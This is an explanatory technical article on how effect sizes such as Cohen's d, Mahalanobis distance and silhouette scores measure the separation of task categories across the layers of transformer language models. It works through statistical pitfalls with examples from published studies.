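# How task-specific representations emerge across the layers of transformer language models, measured by effect size

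## Layers, hidden states and task categories

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes the text in a series of steps called layers. Between layers, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which researchers can record. If they run many arithmetic problems and many translation requests through the same model, they can measure how far apart the two groups of recordings are at each layer. They can then plot this gap against the layer to see whether it widens as the text moves through the model.

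### From prompt to prediction

When a language model is given the prompt "Ann has 3 pens and buys 4 more. How many pens does she have?", its tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has 16 tokens if each word, digit and punctuation mark gets its own. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table called the embedding. All these vectors have the same length, which is 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Some models also add information about word order at this stage, while others add it inside the layers. Before that information is added, the two occurrences of "pens" have identical vectors.

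Then come the layers. Each has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from one token's vector to another's, and in the models at issue here it runs only forwards, so a token receives from itself and from the tokens before it. The second, a feed-forward network (often abbreviated MLP), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, as the formulas for the Qwen-2.5 models in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) make plain. For one token,

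$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the feed-forward network adds. Applied over and over, this means that the vector after the last layer, $L$, is the original embedding plus everything that any layer has added since:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no computing of its own, and a layer can affect later layers only by adding to it. On this account, whatever goes into the stream stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. The identity of the original word may therefore still be present near the top of the model, after other layers have added information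 about grammar, meaning or task.

At the question mark in Ann's problem, attention can bring in information from all 15 tokens before it. After the last layer, the model rescales the question mark's vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A competent model should put most of the probability on "7", or on a word that could start a sentence like "She has 7 pens".

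### Recording the model at every depth

A hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer. Since this vector has the same length at every layer, researchers can measure it at any layer, not just the last. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for the most common software library for running these models, describes an output with one hidden state for the embedding and one for each layer. A model with 24 layers thus gives 25 vectors per token, and a researcher can compare the same set of prompts at each of the 25 depths.

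Studies differ in which token's hidden state they use. Many take the last token of the prompt, because only that position can attend to the whole text. Others average over several tokens.

Papers also differ in how they number the layers. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), a study of 35 models, leaves out the embedding and counts from zero, so its "layer 10" is the output of the eleventh layer. In the 24-layer model Pythia-1.4B, this puts layer 10 at 42% depth, while counting from one would put the same vector at 46%. Peaks reported in different papers can therefore differ by about four percentage points because of numbering alone, and by more in models with fewer layers.

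These percentages are relative depths, meaning a layer's position as a share of the model's total layers. Researchers use them to plot models of different sizes on one axis. For example, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, plot GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers this way, so that layer 6 of the smallest lines up with layer 24 of the largest. However, layers at the same relative depth don't necessarily have the same function in different models. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared models from the Qwen and Phi families at five relative depths on 128 prompts. The contrast it measured was largest at 75% in Qwen, while Phi showed only a small contrast, at 50%.

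### Arithmetic problems and translation requests

A task category is a label that a researcher gives to prompts that require the same kind of work. The label is not part of the model's input. The two categories used as running examples are arithmetic word problems, such as the one about Ann's pens, and translation requests, such as "Translate into French: The museum closes early on Sundays."

Arithmetic problems and translation requests differ in vocabulary and format as well as in task. Arithmetic problems are full of digits and phrases like "how many", while translation requests contain "translate" and the names of languages. The arithmetic problems are short stories followed by a question, and the translation requests are an instruction, a colon and a piece of text. Any gap between the two groups of hidden states could come from any of these three differences, or from all of them together.

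Differences in prompt format can separate task categories even before the first layer. Suppose every arithmetic problem ends in a question mark and every translation request in a full stop, and the researcher records the last token. At depth zero, that token's vector is the embedding of "?" or ".", so the two categories are perfectly separate because of punctuation alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites real cases from earlier work, in which highly accurate classifiers turned out to exploit the format of the task. Separating the effect of task from the effects of vocabulary and format requires controls designed for that purpose.

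Much of the argument over such curves is about whether lexical, syntactic or semantic information produces the gap at a given depth. Lexical information is about which words or tokens appear in the text. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" are lexically the same because they contain the same words, though they describe different events. Syntactic information is about how the words fit together grammatically. "The dog chased the cat" and "It was the cat that the dog chased" describe the same event with different constructions. Semantic information is about meaning, which can stay the same when the wording changes. "The doctor bought a car" and "A physician purchased an automobile" mean nearly the same thing, though they share no word except the article.

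Some properties of a sentence are hard to classify as either lexical or semantic. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) follows an established benchmark in treating the tense of the main verb as semantic, but English usually marks tense in the verb's form, so a purely lexical representation would capture it too. Tasks can also be hard to separate from wording. "Translate this into French" and "How would a Parisian put this?" make the same request in different words. A representation of the task, in the sense most researchers intend, should place these two prompts close together and far from prompts for other tasks, which a representation of vocabulary would not necessarily do.

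### Linear probes

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a property is present in hidden states. The probe is a simple classifier trained on recorded hidden states while the model stays fixed. For two categories, such as arithmetic and translation, it learns a vector $w$ with one weight for each number in the hidden state $h$, plus a constant $b$. It classifies the state as arithmetic if $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero and as translation if it is below. Training the probe therefore means looking for a flat boundary with one category on each side.

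Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that classify images. In one such network, ResNet-50, a probe on an early block got 94% of its answers wrong, and the error fell almost without interruption to 31% at the last block they tested. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on moves in the board game Othello. They used probes to predict the state of each square on the board, and accuracy again rose over the layers.

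The probe improves with depth in such curves, even though deeper layers cannot hold more information about the picture. Each layer of an image network computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so it can't add any. Alain and Bengio explain that the deeper layers rearrange the information so that a flat boundary can separate the classes. A probe measures how easy a property is to read, which can increase while the total amount of information falls. In a language model, the information in all the tokens' vectors taken together also cannot increase from layer to layer, but a single token's vector can gain information from elsewhere in the prompt through attention.

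A probe can read a property from a model's vectors even when the model does not use that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, identifies this as one of the method's main limitations. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success reveals a correlation but leaves open whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Ravichander and colleagues had already tested this on sentence encoders of a type older than the transformer. They trained the encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read tense from the resulting vectors with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started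 with, since accuracy was only 60 to 63% for encoders that started with random word vectors.

The more direct test is to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test on Llama-2-7B in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They fitted probes to read the year from the hidden state at layer 8. Then they took a prompt about someone born in, say, the 1920s, replaced the part of its hidden state that lay along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved accordingly. The prediction did not move accordingly with the probe that read the year best, and the squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights read the year less well but reduced that error to 7.1,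 and a direction chosen directly for its effect on the output reduced it to 6.4.

So the model's predictions do depend on something like birth year, and the best-reading probe had simply settled on a direction with next to no influence on them. (Emneby and colleagues scored their probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to, which flatters the best reader somewhat, though not in a way that could explain the failed intervention.)

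The layers where a probe can easily read information can differ from the layers where that information affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the probe could easily read the count from those same tokens, but they no longer affected the answer. These are image models with a narrow task, and language models may behave differently. But effect sizes, like probes, are computed from recorded activations, so the layer where two categories are furthest apart may not be the layer where the difference affects the output.

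### Emergence, and why raw distances mislead

In research on language models, "emergence" often refers to abilities that appear as models get larger, or to structure that forms during training. Here it means the growth of separation with depth, from the first layer to the last, in a trained model whose weights no longer change. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on a phase in the middle layers where surface features of the text become harder to read and syntactic and semantic ones easier. Untrained models lack this phase, so this pattern over depth must itself emerge during training. Some separation, however, comes from the architecture. When Alain and Bengio put probes into a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers already reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

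Distances between hidden states cannot be compared directly across layers, because the layers do not share a scale. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so hidden states tend to get longer with depth, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes exponential growth in several models. This growth has little effect on the model's own computation, because in most current designs each layer first rescales its input and, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, depends far more on a vector's direction than on its size. It does, however, increase the distances we measure. Suppose every hidden state at layer 20 were exactly twice as long as its counterpart at layer 10, with nothing else changed. The distance between the average hidden states for arithmetic problems and for translation requests would double, but the two groups would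 overlap exactly as much as before, because the spread within each group would also double. Henry rejects raw distances between group averages because the spread varies from layer to layer. Standardised measures such as Cohen's d divide the distance by the spread, which cancels the factor of two.

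## Computing an effect size at one layer

To compute an effect size at one layer, the researcher collects prompts for two task categories, chooses which token's hidden state will represent each prompt, reduces each hidden state to a single number, and divides the difference between the two groups' means by the spread within the groups.

Skipping the division can produce a steep curve that is mostly an artefact. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass from a teacher model down through generations of student models, measured how far hidden states lie along a trait's direction. The raw average rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, mostly because the hidden-state vectors got longer. As a share of the average vector length at each layer, it rose only from 0.19 at layer 8 to 0.42 at layer 16, and was still 0.42 at layer 24. Dividing by length removes the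 growth in scale, but measuring how much two groups overlap also requires the spread within each group.

### Prompts and token positions

The two sets of prompts should differ in task and in as little else as possible, but other differences are hard to remove. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared reasoning problems with factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 1,024-dimensional hidden states. In the first version of the dataset, prompt length alone separated the categories with an AUROC of 0.994. (AUROC is the probability that a random member of one category scores above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then added two more datasets and matched the overall distribution of lengths, which gave 200 prompts per category and lowered length's AUROC to 0.66. However, a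 classifier given only weighted word counts still reached 0.99, so any effect size from these prompts reflects vocabulary as well as task.

The next choice is which token's hidden state to use. Nabi used the last token of the prompt. Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, compared the last token with an average over all tokens, running 15 long documents through Llama 3.1 8B: an AI agent's "identity document", seven paraphrases of it, and seven documents describing other agents. At layer 8, the effect size was 1.91 with the average and 0.05 with the last token. Vasilenko's explanation is that the last token's hidden state mostly reflects what is likely to come next. That is plausible for a document of about 1,500 tokens, which can end on almost anything, but it is a weaker argument against using the last token of a short question, where what comes next is the answer.

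The effect size also depends on which tokens are averaged. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B play the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They sampled 512 responses per puzzle and grouped them by type of solution. They then measured how often two responses of the same type had more similar hidden states than two responses of different types. This frequency, the AUROC, was 0.58 when they averaged over the whole response and 0.92 when they averaged over only the tokens of the final answer. Some of the increase probably comes from shared wording, since many responses to the same puzzle end in the same expression.

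Averaging over the prompt's tokens gives every word a direct influence on the result, so differences in vocabulary have their full effect. Using only the last token avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on how the prompt ends.

### From a vector to one number

Each prompt now has one hidden state $h$ with $p$ coordinates, but Cohen's d is computed from a single number per prompt. The simplest option is to use one coordinate, though this works badly if the categories differ slightly on thousands of coordinates and strongly on none.

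A better option is to look for an axis that combines many coordinates. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) did this for pairs of languages, using the last token of each sentence in 10,000 to 20,000 translated pairs. At each layer, Srivastav computed 150 principal components, the axes along which the hidden states vary most, and chose the one with the largest absolute Cohen's d between the two languages as the "language axis". This method can miss part of the difference if it is spread across several components.

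The most common option avoids the search by drawing a line from one group's average to the other's. Call the average hidden states of the two categories $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$. The difference-of-means direction is $v = \bar h_A - \bar h_B$, and each prompt's number is its position along that direction:

$$x = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states. Subtracting it shifts both groups equally, so it does not change the effect size. As an example, suppose the hidden states have two coordinates instead of thousands and $\mu$ is set to zero. If the arithmetic prompts average (3, 0) and the translation prompts average (0, 4), the difference is (3, −4), which has length 5. A prompt with hidden state (2, 1) then gets the number (2 × 3 − 1 × 4) / 5 = 0.4.

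After this projection, the two group means differ by exactly $\lVert v\rVert$, their distance in the full space. The projection therefore keeps the whole gap between the means and discards all variation at right angles to it. In Nabi's data, the projection at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out prompts, which were not used to choose the direction. A probe with access to all 1,024 coordinates also reached 1.00. Holding prompts out is essential because a direction fitted to a set of prompts will separate those same prompts partly by chance.

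### Cohen's d and Hedges' g

With one number per prompt, the calculation is the same as for any two groups of measurements. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide written for psychologists, gives the standard formula for two independent groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = w\,s_A^2 + (1-w)\,s_B^2, \qquad w = \frac{n_A-1}{n_A+n_B-2}$$

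For each group, $\bar x$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of prompts. The pooled standard deviation $s_p$ is a kind of average of the two standard deviations that gives the larger group more weight, and $w$ is the weight of group A. A $d$ of 1 means the group means are one pooled standard deviation apart.

In small samples d comes out slightly too large on average. Hedges' g corrects for this:

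$$g = d\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_A+n_B)-9}\right)$$

The correction shrinks d by about 10% with five prompts per category, by 2% with 20, and by a negligible amount with 200. It doesn't address the uncertainty of the estimate, which is usually the bigger problem. In Lakens's example, which uses ten invented ratings for each of two films, the effect size is 1.13 before correction and 1.08 after, but the 95% confidence interval around d runs from 0.16 to 2.06. With ten prompts per category, a curve of d across layers could have bumps of that size from sampling alone.

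When prompts are matched, for example with each sentence in both English and Chinese, researchers can treat the two languages as independent groups, or they can calculate $d_z$ by dividing the mean difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. If the paired measurements correlate strongly, $d_z$ is larger than the ordinary d because taking differences removes the variation that the pair shares. If the same ten people had rated both of Lakens's films, the same ratings would give a $d_z$ of 1.50 instead of a d of 1.13. Researchers who use matched prompts to study hidden states therefore need to report which standard deviation they divided by.

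Researchers often describe a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. The labels are nearly useless for hidden states, because differences in punctuation alone can easily produce a d above 0.8 between categories as different as arithmetic and translation.

### Two layers compared

Suppose a researcher projects arithmetic and translation prompts onto the difference-of-means direction at an early layer. The translation prompts average 1.0, the arithmetic prompts average 1.4, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.8. At a later layer, the translation prompts average 6, the arithmetic prompts average 10, and the standard deviation within each group is 2.

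| | Early layer | Later layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 0.4 | 4 | 10 times |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 times |
| Cohen's d | 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.92 | |
| Accuracy with a midpoint cut-off | 60% | 84% | |

The raw gap grows tenfold, but the spread grows too, and the separation between the groups increases by a factor of four. The last two rows convert d into quantities that are easier to picture:

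$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The AUROC is the probability that a random prompt from the category with the higher mean has a larger number than a random prompt from the other category. The difference between the two numbers averages $d$ standard deviations, and its own spread is $\sqrt2$ standard deviations because the variances of the two prompts add up. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$. The accuracy uses a cut-off halfway between the two means. Each mean is $d/2$ standard deviations from the cut-off, so a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of each category falls on the correct side.

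Both conversions assume that the values in each group are normally distributed and that the two groups have equal variance. These assumptions can easily fail when the prompts come from a mixture of sources. Nabi's reasoning category, for example, combined school word problems with competition mathematics, which might well form two clusters. In such cases, computing the AUROC directly is safer. It is the fraction of pairs, with one prompt from each group, that are in the right order.

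AUROC hits a ceiling. Under the normal assumption, any d above about 5.5 gives an AUROC that rounds to 1.0000, so a curve of AUROC over layers goes flat even if the groups keep moving apart. Cohen's d has no ceiling, as long as its denominator is the spread within the groups.

### Measures that use the whole vector

Some measures skip the projection. Henry computes the separation at layer $\ell$ as the distance between the two average hidden states divided by the total spread within the categories:

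$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

The covariance matrix of category A, $\Sigma_A$, is a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A$, is the sum of the variances of all $p$ coordinates.

This looks like Cohen's d, and the numerator is in fact the same as for the projected d. But the projected d divides by the spread along one direction, while S(ℓ) divides by the spread in all directions at once. For two groups of equal size, this gives

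$$S(\ell) = d\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{within-group variance along } v}{\text{within-group variance in all directions}}}$$

If the $p$ coordinates are independent and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance along any direction is $\sigma^2$ and the total is $p\sigma^2$, so the formula reduces to $S(\ell) = d/\sqrt p$. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 coordinates, $S(\ell)$ would be 64 times smaller than $d$, so a $d$ of 2 would appear as 0.031. In Qwen3-0.6B, with 1,024 coordinates, the same $d$ would appear as 0.063. Readers comparing the two $S(\ell)$ values would conclude that the categories were twice as far apart in the smaller model, even though a classifier would do equally well in both. Applying the labels "small" and "large" to $S(\ell)$ would also be badly misleading for both models.

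Real coordinates are correlated and have unequal variances. As Henry points out, a few of them have enormous variance and dominate the trace. There is therefore no fixed factor for converting S(ℓ) into d, and the factor can change even between layers of the same model. For example, if two layers each have a distance of 4 between the averages and a total variance of 400, S(ℓ) is 0.2 at both. If the variance along the difference-of-means direction is 4 at the first layer and 16 at the second, d falls from 2 to 1 and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. S(ℓ) can therefore stay flat across layers while separability changes.

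Henry accepts this in exchange for a measure that is simple and numerically stable. The textbook alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the full covariance matrix into account:

$$D = \sqrt{(\bar h_A-\bar h_B)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar h_A-\bar h_B)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance, averaged over the two categories. $D$ is the largest d that any projection can achieve. Projecting on the difference of means may give a smaller d, because it ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose the categories differ by one standard deviation on the first coordinate and not at all on the second, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 within each category. Projecting on the difference of means uses only the first coordinate and gives a d of 1. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of their shared noise and raises d to 1.67, which is the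 Mahalanobis distance.

For the same data, $S(\ell) \le d \le D$ always holds. Computing $D$ requires the inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$, which exists only if there are more prompts than coordinates. Nabi's 400 prompts would be too few for 1,024 coordinates, let alone 4,096. Researchers can avoid this problem with shrinkage, which moves the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, but $D$ then depends on the amount of shrinkage.

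Fisher's criterion is a closely related measure. For a given projection, it is the squared gap between the means divided by the sum of the two variances, which equals $d^2/2$ for groups of equal size. (Some authors divide by the average variance instead and get $d^2$.) The projection that maximises it also attains the Mahalanobis distance. Because the criterion is a square, it can be very large. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compares the hidden states of two versions of a model, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe already separated the two versions perfectly at layer 3, but a Fisher ratio did not peak until layer 42, where it reached 767.

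If that ratio is a squared effect size along one projection, it corresponds to a d of about 28, or 39 if it follows the $d^2/2$ convention. Such growth barely improves classification, because a midpoint cut-off already classifies 99.9% of cases correctly at a d of 6. A larger d also doesn't ensure that the direction will separate the groups on new material. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC for the direction found at layer 3 dropped to about 0.55.

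### Distances between pairs of prompts

Another approach is to compute the distance between every pair of prompts, then compare pairs from the same category with pairs from different categories. If the categories are separate, prompts from different categories should be farther apart than prompts from the same category.

Fang and colleagues used measures of this kind to choose a layer for the Game of 24, where each puzzle has at least four types of solution. One was the average distance between the solution types' mean hidden states. This has no denominator, so it increases with vector length just as any raw gap does. Another was the silhouette score, which does not change if all the vectors double in length. For each item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own category and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other category. The item's score is

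$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all items. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that items are about as close to another category as to their own. Layer 32 did well on both the distance and the silhouette score, and Fang and colleagues used it for the rest of their experiments.

With many coordinates, distances can be surprisingly insensitive. Take two categories with a projected d of 2, in a space of 4,096 independent coordinates with equal variance, and let the gap be the same on every coordinate. With enough prompts to make sampling error negligible, the measures would come out as follows:

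| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Cohen's d on any single coordinate | 0.031 |
| Cohen's d on the difference-of-means projection | 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 |
| S(ℓ) | 0.031 |
| Cohen's d on squared distances between pairs | 0.022 |
| Silhouette score | 0.0002 |

All six values describe the same two groups, which a single cut-off can separate with 84% accuracy. The difference between the groups barely affects the distances because they add up the variation on all 4,096 coordinates, and nearly all of that variation is noise. In units of the variance, the average squared distance is 8,192 between two prompts of the same category and 8,196 between two prompts of different categories. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in far fewer directions, so results usually differ less between methods. Still, an effect size from one method is of very little use for predicting what another method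 would give.

### The denominator in *Identity as Attractor*

Even with the method fixed, the choice of standard deviation can more than triple the result. Vasilenko's 15 documents provide a clear case. The identity document and its seven paraphrases make eight documents, which gives 28 distances within the group. Comparing each of the eight with each of the seven other agents' documents gives 56 distances between the groups. At layer 16, the distances within the group averaged 0.0121 with a standard deviation of 0.0034, and those between the groups averaged 0.0329 with a standard deviation of 0.0057. The gap is 0.0208, and these are the effect sizes it can yield:

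| Denominator | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group distances only | 0.0034 | 6.1 |
| Plain average of the two variances | 0.0047 | 4.4 |
| Pooled, weighted by number of distances | 0.0051 | 4.1 |
| Between-group distances only | 0.0057 | 3.6 |
| All 84 distances taken together | 0.0110 | 1.9 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of one group alone gives Glass's Δ, which Lakens recommends when the two groups' standard deviations differ substantially. The ordinary pooled formula gives 4.1, or 4.4 if the two variances are weighted equally. Vasilenko reports 1.886, which matches to three decimals the result of dividing by the standard deviation of all 84 distances. The same calculation gives 1.91 at both layers 8 and 24, where Vasilenko reports 1.912 and 1.907. Rounding in the published means could explain these small differences.

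The standard deviation of all the data is a poor yardstick for separation because it includes the gap itself. As the groups move apart, the denominator grows with them. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the shares of the observations in each group, the result is approximately

$$d_{\text{all}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1+w_A w_B\,d^2}}$$

which can never exceed $1/\sqrt{w_A w_B}$. For two groups of equal size that limit is 2, and for 28 and 56 distances it is 2.12. Near the limit, large changes become almost invisible. With equal groups, an increase in d from 4 to 8 would show up as a change from 1.79 to 1.94. In the two-layer example above, the fourfold increase from 0.5 to 2 would look like a threefold one, from 0.49 to 1.41.

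This compression makes a dip at layer 16 look smaller in Vasilenko's results. With the pooled standard deviation, the effect sizes at layers 8, 16 and 24 are 4.4, 4.1 and 4.4, a dip of about 7%. In the reported figures the dip is just over 1%.

It may also have reversed one of the paper's conclusions. Vasilenko repeated the measurement on only the first 512 or 256 tokens of each document and reports effect sizes of 3.09 and 2.37 at layer 8. Both exceed the limit of 2.12, so they must use a different denominator from the main results. Vasilenko compares 3.09 with the 1.91 for full documents and concludes that truncation amplified the effect. But if the truncated figures use a pooled standard deviation, 3.09 should be compared with 4.4, and truncation weakened the effect.

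Pairwise distances also cause problems for significance tests because they are not independent. The 84 distances come from only 15 documents, so one oddly worded paraphrase would shift 14 of them, seven within the group and seven between groups. Vasilenko's t-test treats all 84 as independent and gives a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻³³ for layer 16. A test that accounts for the dependence would shuffle the labels of whole documents. There are only 6,435 ways to choose eight documents out of 15, so the smallest p-value such a test could give is about 0.00016. That would still be strong evidence that the paraphrases cluster, but the t-test's p-value is 29 orders of magnitude smaller because it counts each document repeatedly. The effect size can still describe these 15 documents, but its confidence interval has to come from resampling documents, not distances.

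### More than two categories

Cohen's d compares two groups. For three or more, such as arithmetic, translation and logical reasoning, the usual measure is the share of variance explained, or eta squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar x_k-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

The numerator measures how far the category means $\bar x_k$ lie from the overall mean $\bar x$, with each category weighted by its number of prompts $n_k$. The denominator measures how far the individual prompts lie from the overall mean. An η² of 0 means the categories have identical means, and an η² of 1 means all the variation is between categories.

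With two large groups of equal size, $\eta^2 = d^2/(d^2+4)$, so the two layers in the worked example have η² values of 0.06 and 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of all the data, as Vasilenko did, gives a rescaled η². The reported 1.886 means group membership accounts for 79% of the variance in the distances.

Three categories have no single difference-of-means direction. One option is to compute η² separately for each coordinate or principal component. Another is to sum its numerator and denominator over all coordinates, which gives the share of the total variance that lies between categories. For two categories of equal size, this share is $S^2/(S^2+4)$, so, like S(ℓ), it can be tiny even when the categories are almost perfectly separated.

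Eta squared does not show which categories differ. If every category has the same number of prompts and a standard deviation of 1, η² is 0.67 when translation, logic and arithmetic average 0, 0 and 3, and also when they average 0, 1.73 and 3.46. Translation and logic have the same mean in the first case, but their means are 1.73 standard deviations apart in the second. The value also depends on which categories the researcher included, since each new one changes the total variance. For this reason, Lakens warns against comparing η² between studies with different designs.

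One-against-the-rest comparisons give each category its own effect size by treating all the other categories as a single group. This works well for a category that lies off to one side but can fail for one in the middle. If three categories have means of 0, 1.73 and 3.46, and logic is the middle one, the other two have a combined mean of 1.73, so the effect size for logic is zero even though it is well separated from both. The combined group also has a larger spread than any single category, which lowers the effect sizes of the other two. Computing d for every pair of categories avoids both problems, but ten categories need 45 comparisons at every layer.

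## What distorts comparisons between layers

Comparisons between layers go wrong when the error in the effect size changes with depth, because the curve of effect size across layers can then rise, dip or peak while the real separation between categories stays the same. If the effect size is too large by the same factor at every layer, the curve still has the right shape. Several common errors do change with depth, and with about 20 prompts per category, they can be bigger than the effect a researcher is looking for.

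### Fitting and measuring on the same prompts

The difference-of-means direction separates the prompts it came from even when the two categories are identical. To see by how much, suppose there are $n$ prompts per category and $p$ independent coordinates, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no true difference at all. The average of $n$ prompts has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ on each coordinate, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. Summing over all $p$ coordinates gives the squared length of the difference:

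$$\lVert v\rVert^2 \approx \frac{2p\sigma^2}{n}$$

The projection keeps this whole gap, while the spread within each category along $v$ is about $\sigma$, as it is along any other direction. Dividing one by the other gives

$$d_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}$$

With 2,048 coordinates and 20 prompts per category, pure noise produces a d of about 14.3.

Real coordinates are correlated, which lowers this figure. If the hidden states have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ within each category, the squared length of $v$ averages $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n$. The noise in $v$ lies mostly along the directions where hidden states vary most, so the variance along $v$ is about $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, which is more than the average coordinate's. The result has the same form as before, with $p$ replaced by the participation ratio:

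$$d_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{PR}}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions carry a substantial share of the variance. It equals $k$ if $k$ components have equal variance and the rest have none. With a participation ratio of 100 and 20 prompts per category, the chance value of d is 3.2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99.

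| Participation ratio | 20 prompts per category | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2,048 | 14.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The effect size expected by chance grows with the participation ratio, so the curve can rise across layers without any signal. Suppose the participation ratio is 20 at layer 5, 80 at layer 15 and 180 at layer 25. With 20 prompts per category, the chance values are 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, so the curve triples. If the participation ratio were the same at every layer, chance would only raise the whole curve.

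Dimensionality changes with depth, and the pattern differs between models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance at each layer. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the number fell smoothly with depth. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it collapsed in the middle layers and recovered only in the last few. An effect-size curve fitted and measured on the same prompts would tend to drift down in the first group and would jump near the end in the second. That jump is easy to mistake for a task representation that emerges late.

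The formula needs the participation ratio, computed within the categories on the study's own prompts, because chance separation depends on the variance. Estimates of dimensionality based on the distances between near neighbours can't replace it. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used such an estimate, which also works when the data lie on a curved surface, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They got values of around 10 in models with 4,096 coordinates, with a peak between roughly layers 7 and 20 in four of their five models. One of those four was Pythia-6.9B, from a family in which Li and Subramani saw a collapse. The two results are compatible because a few directions can hold nearly all the variance while the local structure stays complicated.

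The denominator of Henry's $S(\ell)$ is the total spread, so the participation ratio cancels and the chance value is $\sqrt{2/n}$ at every layer (0.32 with 20 prompts per category). A rise in $S(\ell)$ therefore can't come from a change in the chance value, although $S(\ell)$ has the weaknesses already described.

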